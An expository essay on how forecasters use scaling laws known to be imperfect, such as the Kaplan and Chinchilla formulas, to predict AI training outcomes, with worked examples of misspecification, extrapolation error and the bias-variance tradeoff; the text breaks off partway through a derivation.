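# Using scaling-law models known to be wrong to forecast AI capabilities

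## Scaling laws and how capability forecasts use them

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates the resources used to train an AI model to the model's performance. Researchers train a series of small models, record each one's size, amount of training data and performance, and fit a curve to the results. They extend the curve to estimate the performance of a model larger than any in the series. AI companies use these estimates to plan expensive training runs. Forecasters use the same kind of curve to estimate when AI systems will reach a given level of ability.

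Some of the curves behind well-known forecasts are wrong, and the people who use them often know it. A curve may fit past training runs badly, have a mathematical form that no choice of parameters can correct, or track a different quantity from the one being forecast. A wrong curve can still be useful if it is close enough for a particular purpose. Using one raises the questions of when a model known to be wrong can support a forecast, what justifies relying on it, and how forecasters should report the errors they know about.

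### Parameters, tokens, compute and loss

Most of the models at issue are language models, which are networks with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens (a short word, or part of a longer one) and predicts each next token. During a training run, an optimisation algorithm sets the parameters by adjusting them slightly after each batch of predictions so that the predictions improve. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the network processes during the run.

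Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, measured in FLOP. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, the usual estimate is C ≈ 6ND. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains where the 6 comes from. To process one token, the network uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which takes about 2N operations. Working out how to change the parameters takes about twice as many, or 4N. Each token therefore takes about 6N operations, and D tokens take about 6ND.

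The rule leaves out some smaller parts of the computation. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports a fuller count for six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, with totals from 1 percent below the rule's estimates to 10 percent above them. That error is negligible for forecasting, but *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 scaling-law papers, warns that the rule may fail for models that process very long texts at once, because the computation it omits grows with the length of the text.

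Loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better. The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, measured in nats. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 13.5 percent would have a loss of 2 nats, and one that always gave it a probability of 100 percent would have a loss of zero.

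### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained over 400 language models ranging from 70 million to 16 billion parameters. It takes its name from Chinchilla, the larger model they then built to test their conclusions:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, and E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28 are constants that the researchers estimated from their runs.

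E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have, because people can continue most sentences in more than one way. A/N^α is the penalty for limited network size, since a finite network falls short of the ideal predictor however well one trains it. B/D^β is the penalty for limited training, since the network takes a limited number of steps on a limited amount of text. Together, the two penalties are the reducible loss. The exponents α and β set how fast the penalties shrink. With these values, doubling N reduces the first penalty by about 21 percent, and doubling D reduces the second by about 18 percent.

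Two models trained with almost equal compute illustrate the formula. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.690 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993 nats. Chinchilla had only 70 billion parameters but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives a lower loss of 1.690 + 0.084 + 0.163 = 1.937 nats. The formula therefore predicts that the smaller model should do better, and Hoffmann and colleagues report that Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test they ran.

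Theory only partly supports the formula. Hoffmann and colleagues derived its three terms by splitting the total error into parts. Theory for much simpler networks suggested exponents of about one half, but the fitted exponents were well below that. Hoffmann and colleagues also assumed that the data penalty depends only on D, so that the two penalties add. The rival formula of Kaplan and colleagues lets N and D interact, and Kaplan's group also disagreed about how to divide compute between N and D.

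Forecasters usually want loss as a function of compute alone. To get it, they assume that the developer splits a compute budget C between model size N and training data D to minimize loss. At that optimum, making the model slightly larger would lower the loss by as much as the resulting cut in data would raise it. Under this assumption, the reducible loss falls as a power of compute. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) gives the exponent as αβ/(α+β), which is about 0.15 with the Chinchilla values.

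### Why the curve becomes a straight line

A power law is a relation in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. Suppose the floor E is 1.7 nats and the reducible loss halves whenever compute rises a hundredfold. These round numbers are invented, but they are close to what the Chinchilla fit implies.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Reducible loss (loss minus 1.7) | Base-10 logarithm of reducible loss |
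|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2.5 | 0.8 | −0.10 |
| 10^22 | 2.1 | 0.4 | −0.40 |
| 10^24 | 1.9 | 0.2 | −0.70 |
| 10^26 | 1.8 | 0.1 | −1.00 |

From each row to the next, the point moves two units right on a logarithmic compute axis and 0.30 down on a logarithmic loss axis, so the points lie on a straight line with a slope of −0.15. If L − E = K/C^γ, where K and γ are constants, then log(L − E) = log K − γ log C, which is the equation of a line with slope −γ. But the logarithms of the total loss are 0.40, 0.32, 0.28 and 0.26, and a plot of them flattens out.

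Nobody observes E, so researchers have to estimate it along with the other parameters. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns that an error in this floor distorts the exponent. If the floor were 1.75 instead of 1.7, the reducible losses in the table would be 0.75, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.05, and the straight line would bend downwards.

*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) describes the power law as holding only in the middle of the curve. With very little data, a model does no better than a fixed best guess, so the curve there is flat. According to the paper, halving the reducible loss within the power-law range multiplies the required compute by 2^(1/γ). For γ = 0.15, that is a factor of about 100.

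### Residuals, held-out error and extrapolation

A residual is the difference between an observed result and the fitted model's value for it. Small residuals are limited evidence that the model is accurate, because the researchers chose its constants to make them small. A better test is held-out error, which is the model's error on runs not used in the fit, ideally larger ones.

A formula can fit existing runs well and still predict larger ones poorly. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, fitted the Chinchilla formula to a reconstruction of Hoffmann's data. When they used all the runs that Hoffmann's group had grouped by compute budget, the curve matched the data well, including the runs that used the most compute. They then fitted the formula only to low-compute runs and used it to predict high-compute ones. The largest run in the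 second group used fifty times as much compute as the largest in the first. The predictions were worse, and they deteriorated further as the gap widened. Li and Maddison were introducing a rival formula, so they had some interest in this result, but the test is fair.

*Predict before you train* (2026) reports a scaling law for models trained on particle-physics data. The researchers fitted it to runs of at most 3×10^18 FLOP, then trained five more models with up to 113 times as much compute. The law predicted the loss of all five to within one percent, so extrapolating a long way does not by itself make a law fail. Zhao stresses that the architecture, data mixture and training method must stay comparable from run to run. That is easier to arrange within one laboratory's experiment than across a decade of AI development.

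A 1 percent error in predicted loss is also larger than it sounds, at least for language models. By the Chinchilla formula, most of the loss is irreducible, meaning that more parameters and data would not remove it. One percent of Chinchilla's total loss is about 8 percent of its reducible loss. If reducible loss falls with compute at an exponent of 0.15, that error is equivalent to misjudging compute by a factor of about 1.6.

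Extrapolation means using a curve outside the range of the runs that produced it. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) calls prediction in unseen regimes "the primary practical use of a scaling law". Forecasters must extrapolate because they ask about systems that do not exist yet. Fitting a law also takes dozens or hundreds of runs, and nobody can afford hundreds of runs at the largest scale.

The largest training runs already use far more compute than the experiments used to fit published scaling laws. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. In mid-2026 it listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at approximately 5×10^26 FLOP. That is about 170,000 times the largest of the nine fixed compute budgets in Hoffmann's experiments, which was 3×10^21 FLOP. More recent experiments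 are larger but still far below this scale. The largest held-out runs in *Skaling* (2026) had up to 25 billion parameters and up to 453 billion tokens. Even if one run combined both maxima, the 6ND rule would put it at about 7×10^22 FLOP, and Grok 4 used some 7,000 times as much. Most studies use smaller models than *Skaling* did. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, only 13 trained any model beyond 2 billion parameters. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how far a scaling law can be reliably extrapolated.

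Statistical error bars cover only part of the uncertainty in these forecasts. Zhao and Ren show that uncertainty about the exponent widens the band as the forecast extrapolates further. But they take the floor and the power law as given when they draw the band. If the curve has the wrong form, the true value can lie well outside the band.

### From a calendar date to a capability

A scaling law is only one step in a capability forecast. The forecaster first estimates how much developers will spend by a given date and what hardware they will have, then calculates training compute from those estimates. Adjusting for better algorithms gives effective compute. The forecaster then uses the scaling law to predict loss from effective compute, and another relation to predict capability from loss. Not every forecast uses every step. Epoch's Direct Approach uses loss, for example, while the Biological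 Anchors forecast leaves it out and compares training compute with quantities drawn from biology.

Forecasters estimate what past training runs cost and make assumptions about future spending. Poleg charts Epoch's data in *The price of the frontier* and finds that the cost of the most expensive run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, though there is substantial uncertainty in the estimates. When Epoch AI projected the number of large models through 2030, it assumed a level of investment in the largest run and, reasonably, varied it between a conservative and an aggressive scenario.

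How much training compute a budget buys depends on the price of chips, how many of them are used for training, and how long a run lasts. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and notes that if runs stop getting longer, growth could slow after 2027 unless developers compensate with more chips. Even figures for current compute use are partly guesswork. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers use for research, training, and running finished models.

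Training compute can be calculated when developers publish a model's parameter count (N) and number of training tokens (D), but many no longer do. In some of those cases, Epoch AI has estimated a language model's training compute from its benchmark scores. These estimates are sensible for a database, but a forecaster who uses them to fit capability against compute is partly fitting benchmark scores to themselves.

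Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms since a reference date. If reaching a certain loss took 10^26 FLOP at the reference date and takes 10^25 today, a run of 10^25 FLOP today counts as 10^26 FLOP of effective compute. Researchers can estimate past gains by comparing old and new methods, but forecasters have to assume future gains. They also assume that one multiplier describes the gains at every scale. Li and colleagues cite one study in which better architectures only shifted the irreducible loss, and another suggesting that they do more. If an improvement only lowers the irreducible loss, no single multiplier can represent it.

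The scaling law itself relates effective compute to loss. Measurements support this relationship only within the fitted range, so forecasts beyond that range assume it continues to hold.

Evidence for the last link, from loss to capability, is limited to particular benchmarks and modest extrapolations. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits benchmark accuracy directly to compute, without using loss. Its predictions were off by less than 3 percentage points on average for held-out models with up to 6.7 times the compute of the fitted ones. If compute grows fivefold a year, a 6.7-fold increase takes about fourteen months. Benchmark scores also differ from the abilities forecasters usually care about, such as doing a job or carrying out research, and the link to those abilities is mostly assumed.

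The effect of an error in one link depends on the other links. Suppose a forecaster uses the table above to estimate when the reducible loss will have fallen from 0.8 to 0.1. This takes about a millionfold increase in compute with an exponent of 0.15, and nearly a nine-millionfold increase with an exponent of 0.13. If compute grows fivefold a year, using the wrong exponent moves the date by about sixteen months, which many forecasts could tolerate. If compute growth slows so that it only doubles each year, the same error moves the date by three years.

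## The ways a scaling law can be wrong, and how the error is found

A scaling law can be wrong in four ways. Its formula may have the wrong mathematical form. The form may be adequate, but the estimates of its constants may be poor. The training runs used to fit the law may no longer resemble the runs a forecaster wants to predict. And a quantity that the law treats as constant may change with scale or over time. These faults need different remedies, though people often confuse them. Better estimates of the constants, for example, can fix a law only if its form is adequate.

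### Four faults and how to test for them

If a scaling law has the wrong form, its residuals show a pattern instead of noise, with losses above the fitted curve at some run sizes and below it at others. Adding more runs only makes the pattern clearer. The simplest example is a power law with no floor, fitted to losses that do have one. On logarithmic axes, the fitted law is a straight line but the losses follow a curve, so they lie above the line at both ends and below it in the middle.

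Poor estimates show up when two reasonable ways of estimating the same quantity disagree. Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate how the best model size grows with compute, C, and their headline answer was that it grows as C^0.50. But *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) reports that the constants in their fitted formula imply C^0.46. When Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the same formula, their constants implied C^0.51. Refitting closed most of the gap, so the error was probably in the estimation rather than in the formula's form.

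Scaling laws are easy to estimate badly, because quite different constants can give almost the same curve over the fitted range. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, fitted a power law with a floor to a series of small runs and checked it against a run of about 8×10^19 FLOP. The floor was 2.01 nats. Including one more measurement in the fit lowered it to 1.78, and including two more lowered it to 1.68. The three curves differ by only about 0.05 nats at 8×10^19 FLOP, but at 5×10^26 FLOP, roughly the compute of Grok 4, they give losses of 2.20, 2.05 and 1.98 nats. A forecaster using the first curve would predict that loss never reaches 2.0 nats, while one using the third would predict that it does so at about 3×10^26 FLOP.

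A law with a good form and good estimates can still be wrong for runs that use different data or a different training recipe, because its constants depend on both. *Skaling*, a 2026 paper from Meta, gives the constants of the Chinchilla formula for two modern collections of runs. For Farseer, a public collection, α is 0.27 and β is 0.24. For SK-Grid, Meta's own collection, α is 0.34 and β is 0.31. If developers split compute optimally, halving the reducible loss would take about 230 times as much compute with the Farseer constants and about 70 times as much with the SK-Grid ones.

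Forecasters can test for this fault by measuring the law's error on larger runs that were not used to fit it. Those runs have to come from the kind of training the forecast is about. Holding back the largest runs of an old experiment shows how well the law extrapolates within that experiment, but it cannot show whether the law holds for methods developers have adopted since.

The remaining fault is that a supposed constant changes with scale. A forecaster can check for this by fitting the law to successive ranges of compute and seeing whether the exponent changes. Sometimes it takes less work to extend a set of laws to larger scales and check whether they contradict one another. If two laws cannot both hold at some larger scale, at least one must change before that scale.

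Some recent formulas let the exponent drift as compute increases. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies models that predict what a robot's cameras will show after it moves. It fits L(C) = A·C^(α − γ ln C) + E and reports that this formula predicts model quality well beyond the scale of the fit. However, a forecaster who uses it has to extrapolate the curve's bend, set by the extra constant γ, as well as its slope.

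### What a fit finds when the form is wrong

Textbook estimation assumes that the model is true for some values of its constants, and that more data brings the estimates closer to those values. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982), by the econometrician Halbert White, proves that even when no values make the model true, the estimates still converge under fairly general conditions as data accumulate. They converge to the values that bring the model as close as possible to the process that produced the data.

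"Close" has an exact meaning here. White measured the gap between model and reality by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log g(y) − log f(y; θ), where g is the true probability of an observation y and f(y; θ) is the probability that the model gives it with constants θ. The average runs over observations as they actually occur. For a scaling curve with ordinary, evenly sized noise, this comes down to choosing θ to minimise

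∫ [L(C) − f(C; θ)]² p(C) dC

where L(C) is the true loss at compute C, f(C; θ) is the formula's value, and p(C) describes how the researchers spread their runs over the range of compute.

The term p(C) causes trouble for forecasters because, if the formula is wrong, θ is a compromise that depends on where the runs lie. When the formula is right, the same θ makes the squared gap zero everywhere, so the location of the runs doesn't matter.

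The invented figures in the previous section's table have a floor of 1.7 nats. If a researcher leaves out the floor and fits a pure power law to them, the best exponent is 0.038 between 10^20 and 10^22 FLOP, but 0.012 between 10^24 and 10^26. A researcher who extrapolated from the smaller budgets would predict a loss of 1.48 nats at 10^26 FLOP, which is below the floor.

More runs between 10^20 and 10^22 FLOP would not help this researcher. They would only shrink the error bars around an exponent of about 0.038, which is useless at 10^26 FLOP. White also derived standard errors that remain valid when the model is wrong, but these measure uncertainty about the best available approximation, not how far that approximation is from the truth.

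### Kaplan's allocation law against Chinchilla's

The best-documented wrong scaling law concerns how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is compute, which leaves training data to grow as C^0.27. Under this law, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as many tokens. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow as C^0.50, or about 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute.

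The gap between Kaplan's law and Chinchilla's becomes large at the frontier. Chinchilla's training run used 5.88×10^23 FLOP. Taken at face value, Kaplan's law implies using that compute to train a model of roughly 800 billion parameters on about 120 billion tokens, more than ten times Chinchilla's size and less than a tenth of its data. By the Chinchilla formula, that model would have had a loss of about 2.05 nats instead of 1.94. Splitting compute Chinchilla's way could have reached 2.05 nats with something like a tenth of the compute. According to Porian and colleagues, Kaplan's law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, so the mistake was expensive.

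Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the cause was the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan's group used the same long schedule for every run, so the shorter ones ended before the rate had come down. Porian and colleagues tested this explanation and several others by reproducing the Kaplan result and then removing the peculiarities of its method. They analysed over 900 training runs with 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters. The table gives their results on a large collection of web text.

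| Training and counting method | Exponent for best model size | Implied best size at Chinchilla's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Close copy of Kaplan's set-up | 0.835 | about 3 trillion |
| Also count the final layer's computation | 0.706 | 787 billion |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.602 | 292 billion |
| Also match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 183 billion |
| Tune the optimiser for each size, with no decay | 0.497 | 77 billion |

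The final layer converts the network's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan's group left out this layer when counting compute. In the reproduction, the omission understates compute by about 10 percent for the larger models but by about 90 percent for the smallest ones. This uneven error changes the slope of the relation between compute and the best model size.

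The warm-up is the start of a training run, when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan's lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.57 billion tokens, which is reasonable for a large model. But a small model on a small compute budget should sometimes train on fewer tokens than that in total. These models had to train for longer than was efficient to get past the warm-up, so the best use of a small budget seemed to be training too small a model on too much data. The problem went away as budgets grew, so the best model size appeared to rise steeply with compute.

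The optimiser settings also contributed to the error. Kaplan's standard batch was about half a million tokens per step, so an efficient run for a small model had only a few hundred steps. When Porian's group chose the batch size and learning rate separately for each model size, they got an exponent within 0.6 percent of one half. They used a constant learning rate, so although decay improves the loss, Hoffmann was mostly wrong to attribute the discrepancy to it.

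A researcher who looked only at the quality of the fit would not have noticed any of this. The close copy of Kaplan's set-up had the highest R² of the five rows, at 0.999, where R² is the share of variation that a fitted line accounts for and 1 is perfect. Its 95 percent confidence interval was also narrow, from 0.82 to 0.85.

Pearce and Song approached the same puzzle with algebra. Kaplan's group did not count embedding parameters, which store a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Embeddings are a trivial part of a large model and most of a very small one. Pearce and Song related the two counts by

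N_total = N + ω·N^(1/3)

where N leaves out embeddings and ω is about 47,500, a value they fitted to the models in Hoffmann's study. The two kinds of parameter are equal in number when N is about 10 million, well inside the range of models that Kaplan's group trained, which ran from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion.

They then put this relation into the Chinchilla formula and found that the best N does not grow as a power law in compute. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, the local exponent starts at about 0.76 for tiny models, rises to around 0.85 near the crossover at 10 million parameters and then falls towards 0.51. When Pearce and Song simulated runs over Kaplan's range and fitted a single power law to them, they got an exponent of 0.78 with the refitted constants and 0.74 with Hoffmann's original ones. So if Chinchilla's law were exactly true, a researcher who counted as Kaplan did,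 on models of Kaplan's size, would still have reported something close to 0.73, which is an example of White's result.

The two explanations only partly agree. Pearce and Song attribute nearly the whole discrepancy to how parameters are counted. Their experiment with five tiny models supports this, giving exponents of 0.49 when all parameters are counted and 0.74 when embeddings are left out. In Porian's reproduction, counting accounts for less than half of the fall from 0.835 to 0.497. Part of the difference comes from the starting point, since Kaplan's raw exponent was 0.88 and a correction for batch size reduced it to 0.73. Porian's group trained at about Kaplan's scale, with roughly a thousand times the compute of Pearce and Song's experiment, so their result is the better guide to what happened in 2020. Pearce and Song still show that the miscount alone would have been enough to produce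 nearly all of the discrepancy.

The Kaplan error is hard to assign to one kind of fault, because a pure power law was the wrong form for the quantity Kaplan's group measured, and the group's small runs were also a poor sample of well-tuned training. Both problems fade as models grow, so a law fitted to small models went wrong when developers applied it to large ones.

### The contradiction Kaplan's group found in its own laws

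Kaplan and colleagues noted in their own paper that their scaling laws could not all hold indefinitely. Limiting overfitting, which happens when a model learns its training text at the expense of new text, required data to grow as about C^0.54, where C is training compute. Their recipe for efficient training increased data only as C^0.26.

Kaplan's group estimated where their compute and data laws begin to conflict. In the compute law, loss falls as C^−0.050, and in the data law, it falls as D^−0.095. If D grows as C^0.26, the data law lets loss fall only as about C^−0.025, which they rounded to −0.03. Because this is half as steep as the compute law, the compute law must eventually predict losses lower than the data law allows. They put the crossing at about 9×10^23 FLOP, with a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats, but warned that these values could be off by an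 order of magnitude either way.

The paper's published constants support both the estimate and the warning. If data grows as the appendix lists, at 2×10^10 tokens times C^0.27 (where C is compute in units of 8.64×10^19 FLOP), the curves meet at about 1×10^24 FLOP and 1.67 nats. If it grows as the main text gives, at 4×10^10 tokens times C^0.26, they meet at about 9×10^24 FLOP and 1.49 nats. Changing an exponent by 0.01 and a constant by a factor of two therefore moves the crossing nearly tenfold. Either way, Grok 4 used at least fifty times the compute at which the curves meet, so the laws could not all have held up to the scale of today's largest runs.

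Kaplan's group thought the obvious interpretation was that their laws broke down at or before the crossing. They also conjectured that the crossing marks the point where language models have extracted all the reliable information in text, which would put the floor on loss at roughly 1.7 nats. Two years later, the Chinchilla fit gave a floor of 1.69. The match is probably luck, because the two groups used different text and different tokens, Kaplan's constants allow anything from about 1.5 to 1.7, and refitting Chinchilla moved its floor to 1.82.

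A better explanation is that the contradiction came largely from the error in the allocation law. If data grows as C^0.50, as Hoffmann's group recommended, then loss falls as C^−0.048 under Kaplan's data law. That is almost as steep as the compute law, so the two lines barely converge. The contradiction was a warning available in 2020 to anyone with the paper, but it did not show which equation was wrong.

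Kaplan correctly predicted that loss would keep falling smoothly as models grew, that larger models would learn more from each token, and that the loss curve would eventually need a floor. The paper's advice on allocating compute was wrong, as was its remark that "big models may be more important than big data".

The pure power law for loss also failed, although it looked accurate within its range. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, a 2022 forum post, expresses the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws as functions of compute, with some terms adjusted to make them comparable. At 10^20 FLOP, the Kaplan curve gives a loss of 2.64 nats and the Chinchilla curve gives 2.61. At 10^22 the losses are 2.10 and 2.14, but at 10^26 they are 1.32 and 1.80.

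The missing floor would have been hard to detect in Kaplan's data. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate losses over Kaplan's range, with Kaplan's way of counting, and a power law without a floor fitted them well. Its exponent was 0.066 or 0.069, depending on which Chinchilla constants they used, compared with the 0.057 that Kaplan's group reported for its unadjusted runs.

### Errors in Chinchilla's inputs

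Chinchilla's rule that a developer should use about 20 tokens for each parameter rests on ambiguous parameter counts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) recalculated the size of all 50 models in Hoffmann's paper from their listed dimensions. The standard formula gave a size different from the reported one for every model, by 7.4 percent on average and 15.2 percent at most. A variant that counts five blocks of attention parameters per layer instead of four matched the reported size for 44 of the 50.

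The refitted law's compute-optimal ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter with each of the three sets of counts, so the choice among them mattered little. The ratio fell slightly, by 0.6 to 1.2 tokens per parameter for each tenfold increase in compute, but the uncertainty was too large to conclude much from this decline.

Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately corrupted the parameter counts to see what would break the rule. Multiplying every count by the same number changed the recommended ratio but left it steady across budgets. The fitted value of A offsets the error, because replacing N with cN and A with A·c^α leaves A/N^α unchanged. Random noise mostly widened the uncertainty.

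Adding the same number to every parameter count distorted the fitted law more. An extra 40 million parameters nearly doubles the count for the smallest model in the study, which has 42 million, but barely changes the count for one with 16 billion. This shifts the points for small models along the size axis much more than those for large models, so the slope varies with N and the single fitted exponent is a compromise. As the added constant went from about −40 million to +40 million, α rose from 0.20 to 0.48, while β hardly changed. The best model size grows with compute as C^(β/(α+β)), so if β is about 0.37, as in the refitted law, the exponent for model size falls from about 0.65 to 0.43. Making the errors in the counts grow steadily from the smallest model to the largest also changed this exponent.

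Leaving out embeddings is roughly an error of this additive kind, since it removes a large share of a small model's parameters and almost none of a big one's. Schaeffer and colleagues make this comparison, noting that including embeddings in Pearce and Song's experiment raised α from 0.135 to 0.366. With β near 0.37, that change accounts for the whole difference between Kaplan's exponent of 0.73 and Chinchilla's 0.50.

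Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that practitioners can keep relying on Chinchilla. Their evidence supports this for the known ambiguity in the parameter counts. But all their tests refit the same formula to the same runs, so they show that the rule tolerates errors in the inputs but don't check whether the formula has the right form.

### Errors in Chinchilla's form

Hoffmann and colleagues assumed that the best model size follows a power law in compute, but they found that it fell below the fitted line at their highest budgets. They concluded that they might still be overestimating how large the biggest models should be. An exponent of 0.50 is then an average over the budgets they tested, and the right value at larger budgets could be lower.

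Porian and colleagues also found curvature, in their case in the best achievable loss, for which Kaplan's group had reported a nearly perfect power law. Porian's group attributes the difference partly to how Kaplan's group counted compute and partly to the higher compute budgets in Hoffmann's experiments, where loss comes closer to its floor. A power law with a floor extrapolated well when fitted to Porian's tuned runs but poorly when fitted to the others. Badly tuned training may therefore cause some of the curvature in scaling curves.

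*Skaling* gives the most direct test of the Chinchilla form. Because the Chinchilla formula adds its two penalties, it implies that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. The mixed derivative ∂²L/∂N∂D is therefore zero everywhere, whatever the constants. The Meta researchers estimated this derivative from the Farseer runs without assuming any scaling law, and found that it was nonzero everywhere on the grid. It was mostly negative, which means that growing the model and the data together usually lowers the loss by more than the sum of the separate gains.

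The residuals fit this finding. Across a grid of model sizes and token counts, the Chinchilla formula is accurate in the middle and wrong by several percent in the corners, with the sign of the error alternating from one corner to the next. The new formula raises the sum of the penalties to a power:

L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

The formula reduces to the Chinchilla formula when the exponent k is 1, but the value that best fits the Farseer runs is about 0.41. Kaplan's formula also raised a sum to a power, so this formula restores the coupling between model size and data that Hoffmann's group dropped in 2022.

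To compare how well the formulas forecast, the researchers sorted Farseer runs into 14 groups by their ratio of tokens to parameters. They held out the eight runs in each group that used the most compute, 112 in all, and fitted every formula to the rest. The table gives the average error on the held-out runs.

| Tokens per parameter | Chinchilla form | Skaling form | Separate power law for each ratio |
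|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 to 7 | 1.52% | 0.45% | 1.32% |
| 10 to 40 | 3.47% | 0.88% | 0.77% |
| 56 to 158 | 1.94% | 0.42% | 0.86% |
| All 112 runs | 2.34% | 0.60% | 0.99% |

Overall, the new form's error is 3.9 times smaller, but forecasters can learn more from how unevenly the Chinchilla errors are spread. They are worst at 10 to 40 tokens per parameter, the range around Chinchilla's own recommendation, so the average error of 2.34 percent would mislead anyone forecasting models trained that way. The Chinchilla form had an R² of 0.995 on Farseer runs inside the fitted range, so the close fit again did not reveal the problem.

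The last column shows that a plain power law with a floor, fitted separately at each ratio, did better than the Chinchilla form throughout and slightly better than the new one between 10 and 40 tokens per parameter. Someone who only wants to predict loss along one fixed recipe may not need to describe size and data jointly.

The case for the new form is weaker outside this test. On seven much larger Farseer runs, the two forms were nearly tied, with an average error of 2.31 percent for the new form and 2.46 percent for the Chinchilla form. On SK-Grid, the new form's error was 0.70 percent against 5.17 percent, but on only three runs. On Hoffmann's original data, the two performed about equally well, with the Chinchilla form slightly better for larger models and the new form slightly better for longer training. The researchers suggest that differences in how each laboratory tuned its runs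 may partly explain why size and data interact strongly in one collection and weakly in another. If so, the right form for a scaling law depends on which runs it describes.

The choice of formula also changes the recommended split of compute between parameters and tokens. When the Chinchilla formula is fitted to the Farseer data, the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises slowly, to about 380 at 2×10^25 FLOP. Under the new formula, and in two estimates made without any formula, the ratio falls to between 20 and 40. That would make the ratio a drifting constant. But on SK-Grid, the ratio rises with compute under the new formula, so nobody can yet say which way it drifts in general.

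## When a wrong model predicts better than a more accurate one

On some collections of training runs, the Chinchilla formula is clearly less accurate than a newer formula with one extra constant, but the newer formula isn't always the better choice for forecasting. A forecaster has to estimate every constant from a limited number of noisy runs, and estimating the extra constant badly can add more error to the forecast than leaving it out.

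Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, argues that researchers need a model whose terms match the real causes if they want to explain something, but that a model with the wrong causes may still predict new cases accurately. Her example is Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy, which navigators kept using long after astronomers had shown that it was false. She also found papers in ecology, economics and other fields that wrongly treat a high R² on old data as proof of predictive power.

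### Bias, variance and noise

Suppose that a run at scale x has an expected result f(x), and that its actual result Y differs from f(x) by random noise with variance σ². A forecaster fits a model to earlier runs and gets a forecast f̂(x). If the forecaster could repeat those earlier runs many times, with fresh noise each time, the forecast would vary around some average, E[f̂(x)]. The error of any one forecast then has three parts:

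Y − f̂(x) = [Y − f(x)] + [f(x) − E f̂(x)] + [E f̂(x) − f̂(x)]

To get the expected squared error, square both sides and take the average. The products of different brackets average to zero, because the noise in the new run is independent of the earlier runs and because f̂(x) varies evenly around its own average. Only the squares remain:

expected squared error = σ² + bias² + variance

The noise σ² would remain even if the forecaster knew f exactly. Bias is the gap between the truth and the average forecast, and it comes from using the wrong formula. Variance is how much the forecast changes from one sample of runs to another, and it arises because each sample is limited.

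Adding a missing term to a model removes bias but usually adds variance, because the forecaster has one more constant to estimate. Someone testing a theory wants to keep bias low, even if variance rises a lot. A forecaster cares only about total error and, as Shmueli points out, may do better by accepting some bias in exchange for a larger cut in variance.

### A straight line against the true curve

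Suppose a laboratory makes five training runs, each with ten times the compute of the one before, and wants to forecast a run with a hundred times the compute of the largest. Let x be a run's compute in orders of magnitude relative to the middle run, so the five runs are at x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the forecast is for x = 4. The expected result, which might be the logarithm of the loss, follows a gentle curve, a + bx + cx², and each run adds independent noise with standard deviation σ. One forecaster fits a straight line, which is the wrong form, and another fits the correct quadratic form.

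The straight line gets the slope right on average, because the runs are symmetric around zero. Its height at x = 0 averages a + 2c, since x² averages 2 over the five runs. Its forecast at x = 4 therefore averages a + 4b + 2c, while the truth is a + 4b + 16c, so the line has a bias of 14c. The height estimate has a variance of σ²/5, because it is an average of five runs. The slope estimate has a variance of σ²/10, because the squares of the five x values add up to 10. The forecast multiplies the slope by 4, which multiplies the slope's variance by 16, so the total variance is σ²/5 + 16σ²/10 = 1.8σ².

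The quadratic has no bias, but the forecaster must also estimate c. That estimate depends on how the results vary with x² − 2, the part of x² that a straight line can't fit. Its five values are 2, −1, −2, −1 and 2, and their squares sum to 14, so the estimate of c has a variance of σ²/14. At x = 4, x² − 2 is 14, so the forecast multiplies any error in the estimate of c by 14. This adds 14² × σ²/14 = 14σ², which brings the quadratic's variance to 15.8σ².

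The line therefore gives the better forecast when

196c² + 1.8σ² < 15.8σ²

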